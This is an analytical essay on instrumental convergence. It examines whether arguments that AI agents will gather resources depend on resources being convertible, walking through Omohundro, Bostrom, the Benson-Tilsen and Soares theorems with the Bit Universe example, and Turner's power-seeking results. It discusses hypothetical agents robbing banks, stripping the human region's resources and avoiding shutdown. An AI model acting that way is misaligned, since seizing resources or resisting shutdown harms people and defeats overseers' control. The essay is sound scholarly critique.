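# Does convergent resource acquisition depend on resources being convertible into any outcome?

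## What does it mean to say that resources are convertible?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions for the effects it expects them to have, such as a person, a company, or a sufficiently capable AI system. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. If someone saves money to see the Alps, seeing the Alps is a final goal and having the money is an instrumental one. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have relied on the idea since the late 2000s because it seems to let them make predictions about machines whose final goals nobody knows.

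Convergent resource acquisition is the claim that agents with unrelated goals will all tend to gather resources such as money, energy, raw materials and computing power. This is easy to believe about money, since money buys nearly everything. It is much less clear how far other resources resemble money in that respect.

### Omohundro and Bostrom on gathering resources

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) gave the first widely read version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2008. Omohundro listed several "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have. A drive here means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

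The reasoning uses expected utility, a concept from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number showing how much an agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that an agent that fails to maximise expected utility can lose resources for nothing, so a system able to redesign itself would move towards maximising. It would then want space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because having more of them helps with almost all goals. His running example was a robot that wants only to play chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that the robot needs computing power for its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, which gives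 it a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

Suppose the robot has 100 days and wins 5 games a day on its present computer, for a total of 500. It could instead spend the first 10 days trying to get a faster computer, with an even chance of success, and then win 8 games a day if it succeeds. Success would bring 90 × 8 = 720 wins and failure 90 × 5 = 450, for an expected total of 585. This is more than 500, so the robot tries to get the computer, although its utility function is only about chess. Now replace the faster computer with timber that the robot can neither use nor sell. Spending 10 days trying to get the timber would leave it with 450 wins whether or not it succeeded, so it does better to keep playing chess.

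In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the general claim and gave its standard statement. He argues that some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His sample goals are deliberately odd: counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating decimals of pi, and making paperclips.

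Bostrom argues that an agent like that would still have reason to gather more than a modest stock of resources. He says the value of a resource depends on what one can do with it, which depends on technology, and that with mature technology basic resources "could be processed to serve almost any goal". Extra computers would run the agent's mind faster or for longer, and extra matter would provide backups and defences. Even an agent that cared about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to plan for that region and guard it.

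Bostrom also said that gathering more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to acquire them easily or to convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, or for agents with rivals of similar power. The standard statement of convergent resource acquisition therefore already depends on conversion, at least for agents that have not reached technological maturity.

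### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent takes the actions that it expects to serve its final goals best.
2. Almost whatever its final goals are, an agent can turn additional resources into something that serves them. **(This is the step that needs convertibility.)**
3. So, for almost any final goals, an agent would do better with more resources than with fewer.
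4. Getting the resources costs the agent less than they are worth to it, and no other course of action would serve its goals better.
5. So agents with almost any final goals will try to gather resources.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* reconstructs the argument more compactly, with two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin's objection concerns the meaning of "promotes", but the second premise plays the same role as steps 2 and 3 above, and it rests on the intuition that physical resources are useful for a great many things.

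Two of Sharadin's examples can serve as the ends of a scale of convertibility. One is a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent has a reason to press it, because its effect adjusts to the agent. The other is an umbrella, which is useful to someone who wants to stay dry but not to someone who wants to get wet. A perfectly convertible resource would be a stock of button presses. Timber, electricity and computer chips lie between the two, and step 2 puts them close to the button.

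Step 4 needs separate support even if resources are perfectly convertible, because a thing can be useful and still not worth pursuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), gives a similar warning using the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco. Buying the ticket is better than staying at home, but it is a bad plan if someone else sells the ticket for $400.

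### Convertible and fungible

A resource is convertible if its holder can turn it into, or exchange it for, other things or outcomes. Convertibility is different from fungibility, which means that a resource's units are interchangeable with one another. People often confuse the two by calling money "fungible" when they mean that it can buy anything.

General-admission tickets to a concert are fungible, because any one of them can replace any other. But if the venue forbids resale and refunds, the tickets can only be used to let people into that concert, and an agent with no interest in it gains as little from the thousandth ticket as from the first. If the venue allows resale, the tickets become convertible through exchange for as long as there are buyers. Once the concert is over, they are worthless. The tickets are physically the same in every case, but what a holder can do with them depends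 on rules and on other people.

Resources that are convertible but not fungible are just as common. No two old houses are alike, so they are not fungible, but an owner can sell one and spend the proceeds on nearly anything.

Fungibility makes it easy to speak of "more" of a resource, since identical units add up. Agents who have no use for the resource itself can still benefit from having more of it if it is convertible. Money is both fungible and convertible, so it is a risky example to generalise from.

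### Four parts of the premise

The idea that resources are convertible, as the argument uses it, combines four claims, any one of which can be false while the other three are true.

A convertible resource has to serve many outcomes. A stockpile of vaccine against a single disease helps an agent that wants to eliminate the disease, but not one that wants to calculate decimals of pi, unless that agent can sell the vaccine. This is true even if the vaccine is free, loses nothing in use and harms nobody. A general-purpose resource improves what an agent can achieve for nearly any final goal, while an agent can turn a specialised resource into only a limited set of outcomes.

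Conversion must also not use up too much of the resource. Suppose a dealer buys shop vouchers at 40 per cent of their face value. A voucher then converts into anything that money buys, but at a loss of 60 per cent. Someone who wants goods from that shop can spend the voucher there and lose nothing. The loss therefore depends on the goal as well as the resource, and when it is heavy enough for most goals, a nominally general-purpose resource becomes specialised.

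The resource must also be easy to get and hold. Metal in a distant asteroid may be versatile and easy to work, but most agents have no way to reach it. In Bostrom's most extreme example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit to keep checking that it really has made 32 good ones. Bostrom adds the condition that doing so has no relevant cost to the agent. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, so if every check has even a small fixed cost, the agent will at some point do better to stop. An outsider also cannot assume that costs will be low for a very capable agent. As Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, a cost is something an agent does not want, and the outsider does not know what the agent wants.

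The last claim is that having the resource never sets a goal back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, infer this from the idea that resources can only add to an agent's freedom of action. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make it clearer what the inference requires. Adding options leaves an agent's best option at least as good as before, provided that all the old options remain, are as good as they were, and require nothing extra. In practice, acquiring resources can violate this condition by taking time, changing the agent's surroundings or provoking other people. For example, a hermit who inherits a treasure without paying anything for it is still worse off once it attracts visitors.

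Sienicki and Sienicki add that the longer menu may be no better than the shorter one, since the diner might never order any of the new dishes. The fourth claim therefore gives only limited support to convergent acquisition. If having more never hurts, an agent has one less reason to refuse resources, but its reason to acquire them has to come from their uses.

### Useful to one agent, useful to most

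How many uses a resource needs depends on which of two conclusions it has to support.

One conclusion is about a single agent whose goal is known. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that a machine should seek extra resources if it wants to play chess well and if those resources would improve its play. The second condition is the important one, and a resource with only one use can meet it. A complete library of chess openings would be worthless to nearly every imaginable agent, but the chess-playing machine should still want it. The preferences of other possible agents are irrelevant. In Arbital's example, if a particular oak is precious to you, you will not fell it for wood, even if most of the goals you might have had would favour felling it.

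The other conclusion is a prediction about agents whose goals are unknown, so the forecaster cannot check the second "if". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents the forecaster's ignorance with a random agent, whose utility function is drawn in a way that favours no outcome over any other. In one of Tarsney's senses, something is a convergent instrumental goal if a random agent with two options is more likely to take the one that offers more of it. Arbital sets a higher, admittedly arbitrary standard: a strategy is convergent if it looks like the best available for at least 90 per cent of a large stock of simply describable utility functions. The chess library meets neither standard. If a resource helps with one goal in ten and is a nuisance to acquire for the other nine, an agent with the one goal still has as strong a reason as ever to seek it,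 but a forecaster who does not know the agent's goal should predict that it won't.

Treating the two conclusions as one makes the argument look stronger than it is. If a hundred agents each had a specialised resource that helped with that agent's goal and no other, Omohundro's conditional would be true of every agent, and all of them would gather resources. But someone who didn't know an agent's goal couldn't predict which resource it would seek, and the agents would have little reason to fight over the same resources. Bostrom's warning that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources" for a machine with an alien goal also requires that the matter and energy people depend on be useful for most of the goals such a machine might have.

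Tarsney describes an all-purpose resource that would meet the requirement. Such a resource, like money, energy or computing power, raises an agent's chances of success whatever it is trying to do. A random agent would almost certainly be attracted to having more of it. But Tarsney concedes that treating generic resources as helpful for any end at all "involves quite a bit of idealization".

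## Where does the best-known model of resource acquisition assume convertibility?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote their paper to formalize Omohundro's argument mathematically. They say that the theorems are not difficult and that the model is not meant to be surprising. The paper has still become a standard reference. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) cites it alongside Omohundro and Bostrom as a source of what it calls the "standard model" of instrumental goals. As Thorstad notes, most later theorems start from a different model. That model does not include resources as such.

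The paper's main claim is that "under a very general set of assumptions" rational agents will tend to seize all available resources. Its general model puts almost no limits on what a resource can be, so it does not assume convertibility. The central theorem assumes convertibility as a condition, and the worked example, the Bit Universe, assumes it much more strongly.

### The model

The model's universe has a finite number of regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, the agent chooses one action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there, so an action in one region never directly changes another.

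The agent's stock of resources links the regions. Formally, the stock is a set of items. At each step the agent may assign items to regions, though never the same item to two regions at once, and the items assigned to a region determine which actions are possible there. One action, HALT, needs no items, so the agent always has something it can do. Each region then gives back a set of items, which depends on what the agent assigned to it, what the agent did and what state the region was in. The rule for the stock is:

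next stock = (items left unassigned) ∪ (items given back by the regions)

The symbol ∪ means that the next stock contains everything in either set. An action can therefore use up an item, return it, or produce new ones. For example, sawing a log might use up the log but return the saw.

Each region has its own utility function, which assigns a number to each of its possible states. The agent's total utility is the sum of these numbers in the final state, after the agent has halted, and earlier states don't count toward it. A strategy is a complete plan, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources to carry it out. The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest total utility. If several tie, the model doesn't specify which one the agent picks.

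Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, which lets them describe an agent that has no interest in a region for its own sake. An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility is the same whatever state the region is in. They wanted to answer critics such as Tipler, who had argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant.

### Cheap lunches and free lunches

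An action is null if it gives the agent no items beyond those the agent put in, and non-null if it gives the agent at least one new item. An action preserves resources if the agent gets back everything it put in, with or without new items.

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. The agent may need to use some items, but it never loses them. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no items. Picking berries by hand would be a free lunch, and picking apples with a ladder that can be reused would be a cheap one. The apple-picking plan is compatible with a plan for the other regions if that plan does not need the ladder at the same time.

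Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their definition is stricter than this example suggests, because every single action has to return what the agent put in. A plan that spends energy this year and recovers it next year qualifies only if the whole investment fits into one time step. The theorems therefore do not cover a mine that burns fuel for months before it yields any ore. Such a mine may still be worth digging, but showing that would require a separate argument.

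### The three theorems

**Theorem 1.** If an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal strategy, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region.

The proof starts with the optimal strategy. If that strategy already includes a non-null action in the region, the result holds. Otherwise, the proof replaces the strategy's actions there with the cheap lunch. The agent's stock is then at least as large as before at every step, so the agent can carry out the rest of the plan unchanged. The other regions end up in the same states, and the agent does not care about this one, so the new strategy has the same value as the old one. The paper proves this replacement step as Lemma 1. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so the result for free lunches requires no information about the agent's goals beyond its indifference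 to the region.

This result is about ties between optimal strategies and does not show convergence. If a region is full of junk that the agent can pick up without giving anything up and will never use, Theorem 1 applies, and one optimal strategy collects the junk while another leaves it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude only that it is hard to rule out that the agent will take things. Sienicki and Sienicki's result about added options is of the same kind, and they note that it does not establish whether a trained system would use the extra options well.

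**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the highest utility that the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose that this region offers a cheap lunch, and that there is a plan for the other regions such that:

- the cheap lunch is compatible with the plan;
- the items gained from the cheap lunch supply what the plan needs, when the plan needs it;
- the plan's utility is greater than *u*.

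Then, if the agent is indifferent to the region, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

In the proof, the agent carries out the cheap lunch and the plan together, and gets more than *u* from the other regions. A strategy with only null actions in this region gains no new resources from it, so it can get at most *u* from the others. The agent is indifferent to this region, so the region adds the same constant to both totals. A strategy that takes nothing from the region is therefore never optimal.

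**Theorem 3** covers an agent that cares about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the agent's utility for the region's best state and its utility for the worst. If the plan's utility is greater than *u* + Δ, and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, then every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in the region.

The proof is the same, except that it allows for the worst case, in which taking the resources completely ruins a region that would otherwise have been perfect. Even then, the agent gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

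Theorems 2 and 3 show that the agent will take some resources, but not how much. An agent that lacks only one screw satisfies Theorem 2 by taking one screw. The claim that agents will seize *all* available resources needs further support, which the paper draws from the Bit Universe.

### Where convertibility comes in

An item in the general model can be almost anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an item can represent a technology, which the agent must hold before it can turn certain other items into something new. They also suggest modelling space travel by giving the agent only ineffective actions in distant regions until it has spent the right items. An item could also be a concert ticket, which makes one action possible in one region and does nothing else. The model does not even assume that items are fungible. They are separate members of a set, so representing interchangeable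 units of energy requires many items and rules that treat them alike.

The general model does assume other parts of the premise. Items that the agent leaves unassigned carry over to the next step unchanged, so the agent loses nothing by holding them. Extra items can never leave the agent worse off, because it can always leave them unassigned. Taking items from one region also cannot provoke a response in another, because regions affect each other only through the agent's stock, and no region can affect an item that the agent has not assigned to it.

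The model assumes convertibility by requiring that resources taken from a region the agent does not care about make a better plan possible in regions it does care about. The plan may include steps that turn one resource into another at a heavy loss, as long as enough remains to push utility above *u*. If nothing the agent can make from the resources would do that, Theorem 2 does not apply, however few resources it takes to get them.

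The new resources are worth something only if they change what the agent does in the other regions. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) omits this condition when it restates Theorem 2. In its version, the agent keeps to its best plan for the other regions, adds the cheap lunch, and strictly prefers to take the resources if the combination is worth more than the plan alone. On a literal reading, the combination can never be worth more, because by Lemma 1 an agent that is indifferent to the region and acts the same everywhere else gets exactly the same utility.

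### From one agent to most agents

Benson-Tilsen and Soares read Theorem 3 as a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would call real-world actions convergent instrumental goals, which most agents will have a strong incentive to pursue, if the actions produce more resources than they consume and the gains give agents "the freedom to take various other actions".

The theorems, however, are about a single agent with a given utility function. They would extend to "most agents" only if the conditions of Theorem 2 or Theorem 3 held for most utility functions. The paper does not prove this. It does not put a probability distribution on utility functions or count how many meet the conditions.

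Suppose an agent cares only about the colour of a fence. The fence is white, and the agent already has red and green paint. A shed, to which it is indifferent, contains a tin of blue paint that is free to take. If the agent likes blue best, Theorem 2 applies and every optimal strategy includes a trip to the shed. If it likes white, red or green best, the theorem does not apply and the agent has no reason to go. For a random agent, whose utility function favours none of the four colours in advance, the chance that blue is the favourite is one in four. If the shed instead held pigments that made nine new colours, nine of the twelve possible colours would depend on the shed, and the chance that the agent's favourite was among them would rise to three in four.

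The theorem holds in both versions, and the shed is equally easy to raid. The difference comes entirely from how many things the agent can turn the shed's contents into.

The example makes the favorable assumption that the agent does not care about the shed. An agent with a utility function drawn at random over everything would almost never be exactly indifferent to any region. Theorem 3 would then apply, and its threshold rises with how much the agent cares about the region.

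Tarsney objects more broadly that the theorems assume a lot about the agent's surroundings, such as separate regions and particular rules for how resources produce more resources, and so give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. The separate regions are a real restriction, but the resource rules are loose enough to describe most things anyone would call a resource. The bigger gap is that the paper doesn't show how often the conditions of its theorems hold.

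The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, was more careful on this point in its announcement than the paper is in its introduction. According to the announcement, *New paper*, the model helps show why highly capable agents would "nearly always" try to take resources from places that don't matter to them, as long as those resources are useful enough to justify the resources used to extract them. That condition is correct, but no theorem supports "nearly always".

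### The Bit Universe with four bits per region

In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 1, 0 or X, where 1 and 0 stand for two kinds of order and X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn up to one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can also flip up to one bit in each region, from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, by spending a unit of energy there. It gives each region a weight of zero or more and wants to maximize the weighted number of 1s at the end.

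In a simple example, two regions have four bits each. Region *h*, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat as the region where humans live, starts as 1111, and region *g* starts as 0000. The agent gives *g* a weight of 1 and *h* a weight of 0, and it starts with no energy.

If it leaves *h* alone, it has to burn bits of *g* to improve *g*. It can burn one 0 to flip another and then do the same with the remaining pair, which leaves *g* with two 1s. So *u* is 2. If it burns *h* instead, it can proceed like this:

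| Step | Action in *h* | Action in *g* | *h* afterwards | *g* afterwards | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | burn a bit | none | X111 | 0000 | 1 |
| 2 | burn a bit | flip a bit | XX11 | 1000 | 1 |
| 3 | burn a bit | flip a bit | XXX1 | 1100 | 1 |
| 4 | burn a bit | flip a bit | XXXX | 1110 | 1 |
| 5 | none | flip a bit | XXXX | 1111 | 0 |

This is worth 4, which is more than 2, so Theorem 2 applies and every optimal strategy burns something in *h*.

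Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a stronger result for the Bit Universe: if the agent cares about every region except *h*, and those regions contain at least as many 0s as *h* has bits, then every optimal strategy leaves at most one bit of *h* unburned. Suppose a strategy left two. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent could burn one of the two bits to flip that 0 to a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned a bit that started as a 0, because *h* supplied too little energy to flip them all. It could have burned one of the two bits of *h* instead and used the other to ensure that the spared bit ended up as a 1. Either change increases utility, so the strategy was not optimal.

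The exception for one bit covers ties. If we add a third region with a weight of 1 that starts as 0111, there are five 0s outside *h*. Since *h* can supply only four units of energy, one 0 will never become a 1. The agent can burn this spare 0 instead of the last bit of *h* and lose nothing.

The condition on the number of 0s also matters. If *g* had started as 1110, Theorem 2 would still have applied, but the agent would have needed only one unit of energy and had no use for the other three bits of *h*.

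Now suppose the agent cares about *h*, with a weight of *w* for each 1 there. The best and worst states of *h* differ in value by 4*w*, so Theorem 3 applies if 4 > 2 + 4*w*, that is, if *w* < ½. The threshold is exact in this case, because the agent burns all of *h* when *w* is below ½, but when *w* is above ½ it does best to leave *h* untouched and burn two bits of *g*, for a total of 2 + 4*w*.

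Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that, whatever the agent's values are, it does not leave *h* alone. The case with *w* above ½ is an exception because *h* is already exactly as the agent wants it, but a single bit out of place can be enough to make the agent interfere. Suppose that *h* starts as 1110 and *w* is 0.75. Leaving *h* alone is worth 4.25. The agent can get 4.5 by burning the 0 in *h*, one of the 1s it values in *h* and one bit of *g*, and using the energy to turn the rest of *g* into 1s.

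### What the Bit Universe grants by construction

The agent strips *h* because several things are true in the Bit Universe that need not be true elsewhere.

- **Any bit yields one unit of energy.** A 0 is as good a fuel as a 1, and every region's bits burn equally well. Nothing in *h* is too awkward to use, and burning it needs no energy to begin with.
- **One unit of energy flips any bit anywhere.** Energy from *h* works as well in *g* as it would have in *h*, and none of it goes to waste in between.
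- **Unspent energy keeps.** The agent can gather it long before it has a use for it.
- **The agent acts in all regions at once.** Burning a bit in *h* never takes time away from work in *g*.
- **Only the final state counts, and there is no deadline.** The proof improves a strategy by adding more burns and flips at the end, which works only if delay is free.

The rules about what counts as fuel and what fuel can do are specific to the Bit Universe. The other rules come from the general model. If energy from *h* could flip bits only in *h*, an agent indifferent to *h* would have no use for it, even though the energy would be just as fungible and easy to get.

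The example also covers a narrow range of goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the agent's "values" to mean its weights for the regions, and every agent in the example wants 1s. This restriction matters less than it may seem, because flips work in both directions. An agent that wanted 0s, or some particular pattern of 0s and 1s, could use the energy too. But an agent that wanted as many Xs as possible would get its energy as a by-product and have no use for it.

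Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Tipler. They argue that to show an agent would leave the biosphere alone, one would have to show that stripping it in addition to exploiting space would use more resources than it yields. Showing that space has far more energy than Earth isn't enough. In the model, this follows directly from the agent's ability to act everywhere at once. An agent that had to choose where to work first would have more reason to favor the richer asteroid belt, at least until it ran out of better places than Earth.

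For the real world, "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" cites estimates that each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that its biomass holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, equal to roughly ten days of sunlight. The paper also notes how readily humans have drawn a surplus from the biosphere. Energy is probably the real resource most like those in the Bit Universe, so the argument is most plausible here. But the human record is weak evidence of how well the biosphere would serve an agent with very different goals, because people want food and timber in more or less the form nature provides.

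### Thorstad's criticism and the paper's own limits

Thorstad's objections are mostly about what agents want, not what resources can do. Theorems 1 and 2 concern agents that do not care about a region, and Thorstad finds it unsurprising that such agents would treat its inhabitants badly, just as Thorstad grinds coffee beans every morning with little care for their welfare. But the argument about advanced AI is supposed to cover many kinds of agents, including those that do care about people.

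Theorem 3 covers some of those agents. Thorstad replies that it supports only the mild conclusion that a superintelligent agent will probably meet some trade-off in which it prefers to move resources out of the human region. This conclusion is mild because most actors sometimes can and should move resources from one place to another. Thorstad sees no argument in the theorems for the frightening conclusion that the agent takes enough to disempower humanity permanently. The mathematics supports Thorstad here, since Theorem 3 establishes only a single non-null action.

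Thorstad also notes that philosophers have long discussed how to resist bad trade-offs, and lists risk aversion, bounded utility functions and moral constraints among the remedies. Risk aversion would make no difference in the model, which contains no chance events. Every utility function in the model is already bounded, because all its sets are finite. The agent in the first example can never score more than 4, and it still strips *h*. A bound protects *h* only if the agent can reach the bound without the resources in *h*. Moral constraints would do more, but an agent with them would no longer care only about final states.

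Thorstad also objects that the weights in the Bit Universe presumably come from the agent's designers, who could simply give the human region, *h*, a large one. The agent would then want to move resources into *h*. This reversal depends on convertibility as much as the original result does, because energy from other regions must be able to flip bits in *h*. The objection also assumes that the people in *h* want what the agent wants for *h*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that they probably don't, because an agent with a large weight on *h* fills it with 1s, while human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad answers, fairly, that this claim goes well beyond what the theorems show.

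Thorstad's version of the Bit Universe differs from the original in two ways. It adds up utility over all time steps, whereas the original counts only the final state, and it lets the agent burn 1s but not 0s. If region *g* started as 0000, it therefore could not power its own improvement. In the first example above, *u* would fall from 2 to 0, and taking from *h* would look more attractive than under the original rules.

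Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge many of the model's limits. They say it shows that Omohundro and Bostrom are right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". They grant that independent regions are not entirely realistic, since physics has no built-in boundaries. Their agent is more or less omniscient, so the results do not show which strategies a real system with limited computing power would find. The agent also stands outside its universe, which makes self-preservation and gains in intelligence awkward to represent. The model can include other agents only by assuming that the first agent can predict them.

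The paper does not discuss convertibility as a limitation. Dropping the assumption would require no new mathematics, because the general model already allows items that make one action possible in one region and have no other use.

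## Do the theorems about keeping options open assume it too?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares did not show how many utility functions meet the conditions of their theorems. A later line of work does make claims about most goals. It began in 2019, when Turner, Smith and colleagues defined power mathematically in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. They revised the paper heavily and published it in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

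The theorems are about options, meaning the future situations an agent can still bring about. They do not assume that resources are convertible, because resources do not appear in them. The assumption comes in when someone uses the theorems to predict that agents will gather resources.

### The model and its measure of power

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that makes decisions step by step. It has a finite set of states, each a complete description of the situation. In every state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or, in the general version, the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state.

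A reward function gives each state a number. It replaces the utility function in the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, but the agent collects reward at every step, not only at the end. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A farsighted agent has a γ close to 1.

Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that an agent gets from state *s* onwards if it follows the best policy for its reward function R. Then:

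power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average is over reward functions, each weighted by its probability. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of *n* end states, where it then stays forever. If the best of them has reward M, then V(s) − R(s) = γM + γ²M + … = γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M, so the agent's power is the average reward of its best end state. If the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that average is n/(n + 1). The agent's power is then 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

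Power in this sense is the ability to get whatever one happens to want. As Thorstad notes, an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

### The two rooms

The main example in the 2021 version has an agent that can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down. Once in a room, it cannot leave. Each room has an entrance and two further states, which I will call upper and lower. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of these two states indefinitely or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in the upper state and has to leave that state before returning to it.

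Everything the agent can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, but not the other way round. Turner and colleagues say that the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one, meaning that if we relabel each state on the left as its counterpart, every option on the left becomes an option on the right.

If a reward function favours going left, we can swap the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right. The agent then goes right, because it can get there everything that used to attract it to the left. This pairs every reward function that favours the left with a different one that favours the right.

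Some reward functions that favour the right have no such partner. Suppose an agent gives the upper state on the right a reward of 10, the lower state on the left a reward of 6, and everything else 0. If it is farsighted, it goes right and gets 10 per step. After the swap, the 10 is in the upper state on the left, which the agent can occupy only every other step, so the left-hand room averages 5 per step. The lower state on the right now gives 6 per step, so the agent still goes right.

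This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour the right. Start with any reward function and list all the ways of reassigning its rewards to states. At least as many of these reassignments favour the right as favour the left. Two theorems generalise the example:

- If the options from one state contain a copy of the options from another, the state with more options has at least as much power under most reassignments.
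- If two actions lead into regions that the agent cannot reach in any other way, and one region contains a copy of the other, then going to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal under most reassignments.

Shutdown is the extreme case because it is a state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues show that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions for agents that care only about their long-run average reward.

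A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), measures how strong the tendency is. If one set of options contains *n* copies of another, then at least n/(n + 1) of the reassignments favour the larger set or favour neither. The paper's simplest example is the video game Pac-Man, with three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and survival is better in the other four.

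### From options to resources

A state in the model may include the agent owning a mine, but the mathematics depends only on which states the agent can reach from there. Owning the mine matters if it lets the agent reach states it otherwise could not.

Turner and colleagues did not present the further claim about resources as a theorem. In 2019 they wrote that they believed it, "slightly extrapolating from our results". In the 2021 version, they conjectured that farsighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this. The distinction is easier to miss in the dissertation that collects this work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner 2022). It describes instrumental convergence as the claim that gaining "power and resources" is best for most objectives, and says that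 two of its chapters prove broad conditions under which instrumental convergence holds, but the results in those chapters concern power.

The conjecture follows only if resources open up many outcomes and agents can value those outcomes differently, which again assumes that resources are convertible.

How many outcomes are enough depends on how many the agent already has. Suppose one door leads to 30 end states and another leads to 3 different ones, and the agent's rewards for all 33 are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the first door leads to the favourite with probability 30/33, or about 91 per cent. Turner and Tadepalli's formula gives the same figure, because 30 outcomes contain ten copies of a set of 3, which makes the probability 10/11.

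Now suppose the agent can already reach 30 end states, and a specialised resource would add 3 more. The agent gains from the resource only if its favourite is one of the 3 new ones. The chance of that is 3/33, or about 9 per cent. The other 91 per cent of agents would do as well without the resource, and would turn it down if acquiring it had any drawback.

If an agent can reach *n* outcomes and a resource adds *k* more, the resource helps a fraction k/(n + k) of random agents. The figures for the fence and the paint in the shed follow this rule. A resource that added 3 outcomes for an agent with none worth having would help nearly every agent, however specialised the resource was.

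The specialised resource increases the agent's power, even though most agents have no use for it. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, power rises from 30/31 (about 0.968) to 33/34 (about 0.971).

Turner and colleagues recognized that the optimal action does not always lead to more power. In an appendix titled "Seeking POWER can be a detour", they give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the action leading to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The theorem about optimal actions excludes cases like this by requiring that an agent can reach each region in only one way. But picking up a resource is often such a case, because an agent can usually pursue many of its old options whether or not it picks up the resource first.

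### What counts as a different outcome?

One way to make the theorem fit the resource is to include the resource in the description of each state. "Outcome 12 with the resource in a cupboard" and "outcome 12 without it" are then different states, and the agent's rewards for them are independent. Taking the resource leads to 33 end states and refusing it leads to 30 others, so slightly more than half of random agents take it (33/63, or about 52 per cent). Many of them do so only because they happen to prefer states where it sits in the cupboard.

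This way of counting also gives odd results for things nobody would call general-purpose resources. Suppose the agent could use a sack of sand to lay out any of a million distinguishable patterns of grains, each a separate end state with its own random reward. An agent with 30 other outcomes would then almost certainly want the sand. This count makes sand extremely convertible, though it isn't in the ordinary sense, because almost none of the goals people have in mind depend on which pattern the grains form.

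Thorstad makes a similar point about shutdown with his Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Every state in it is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

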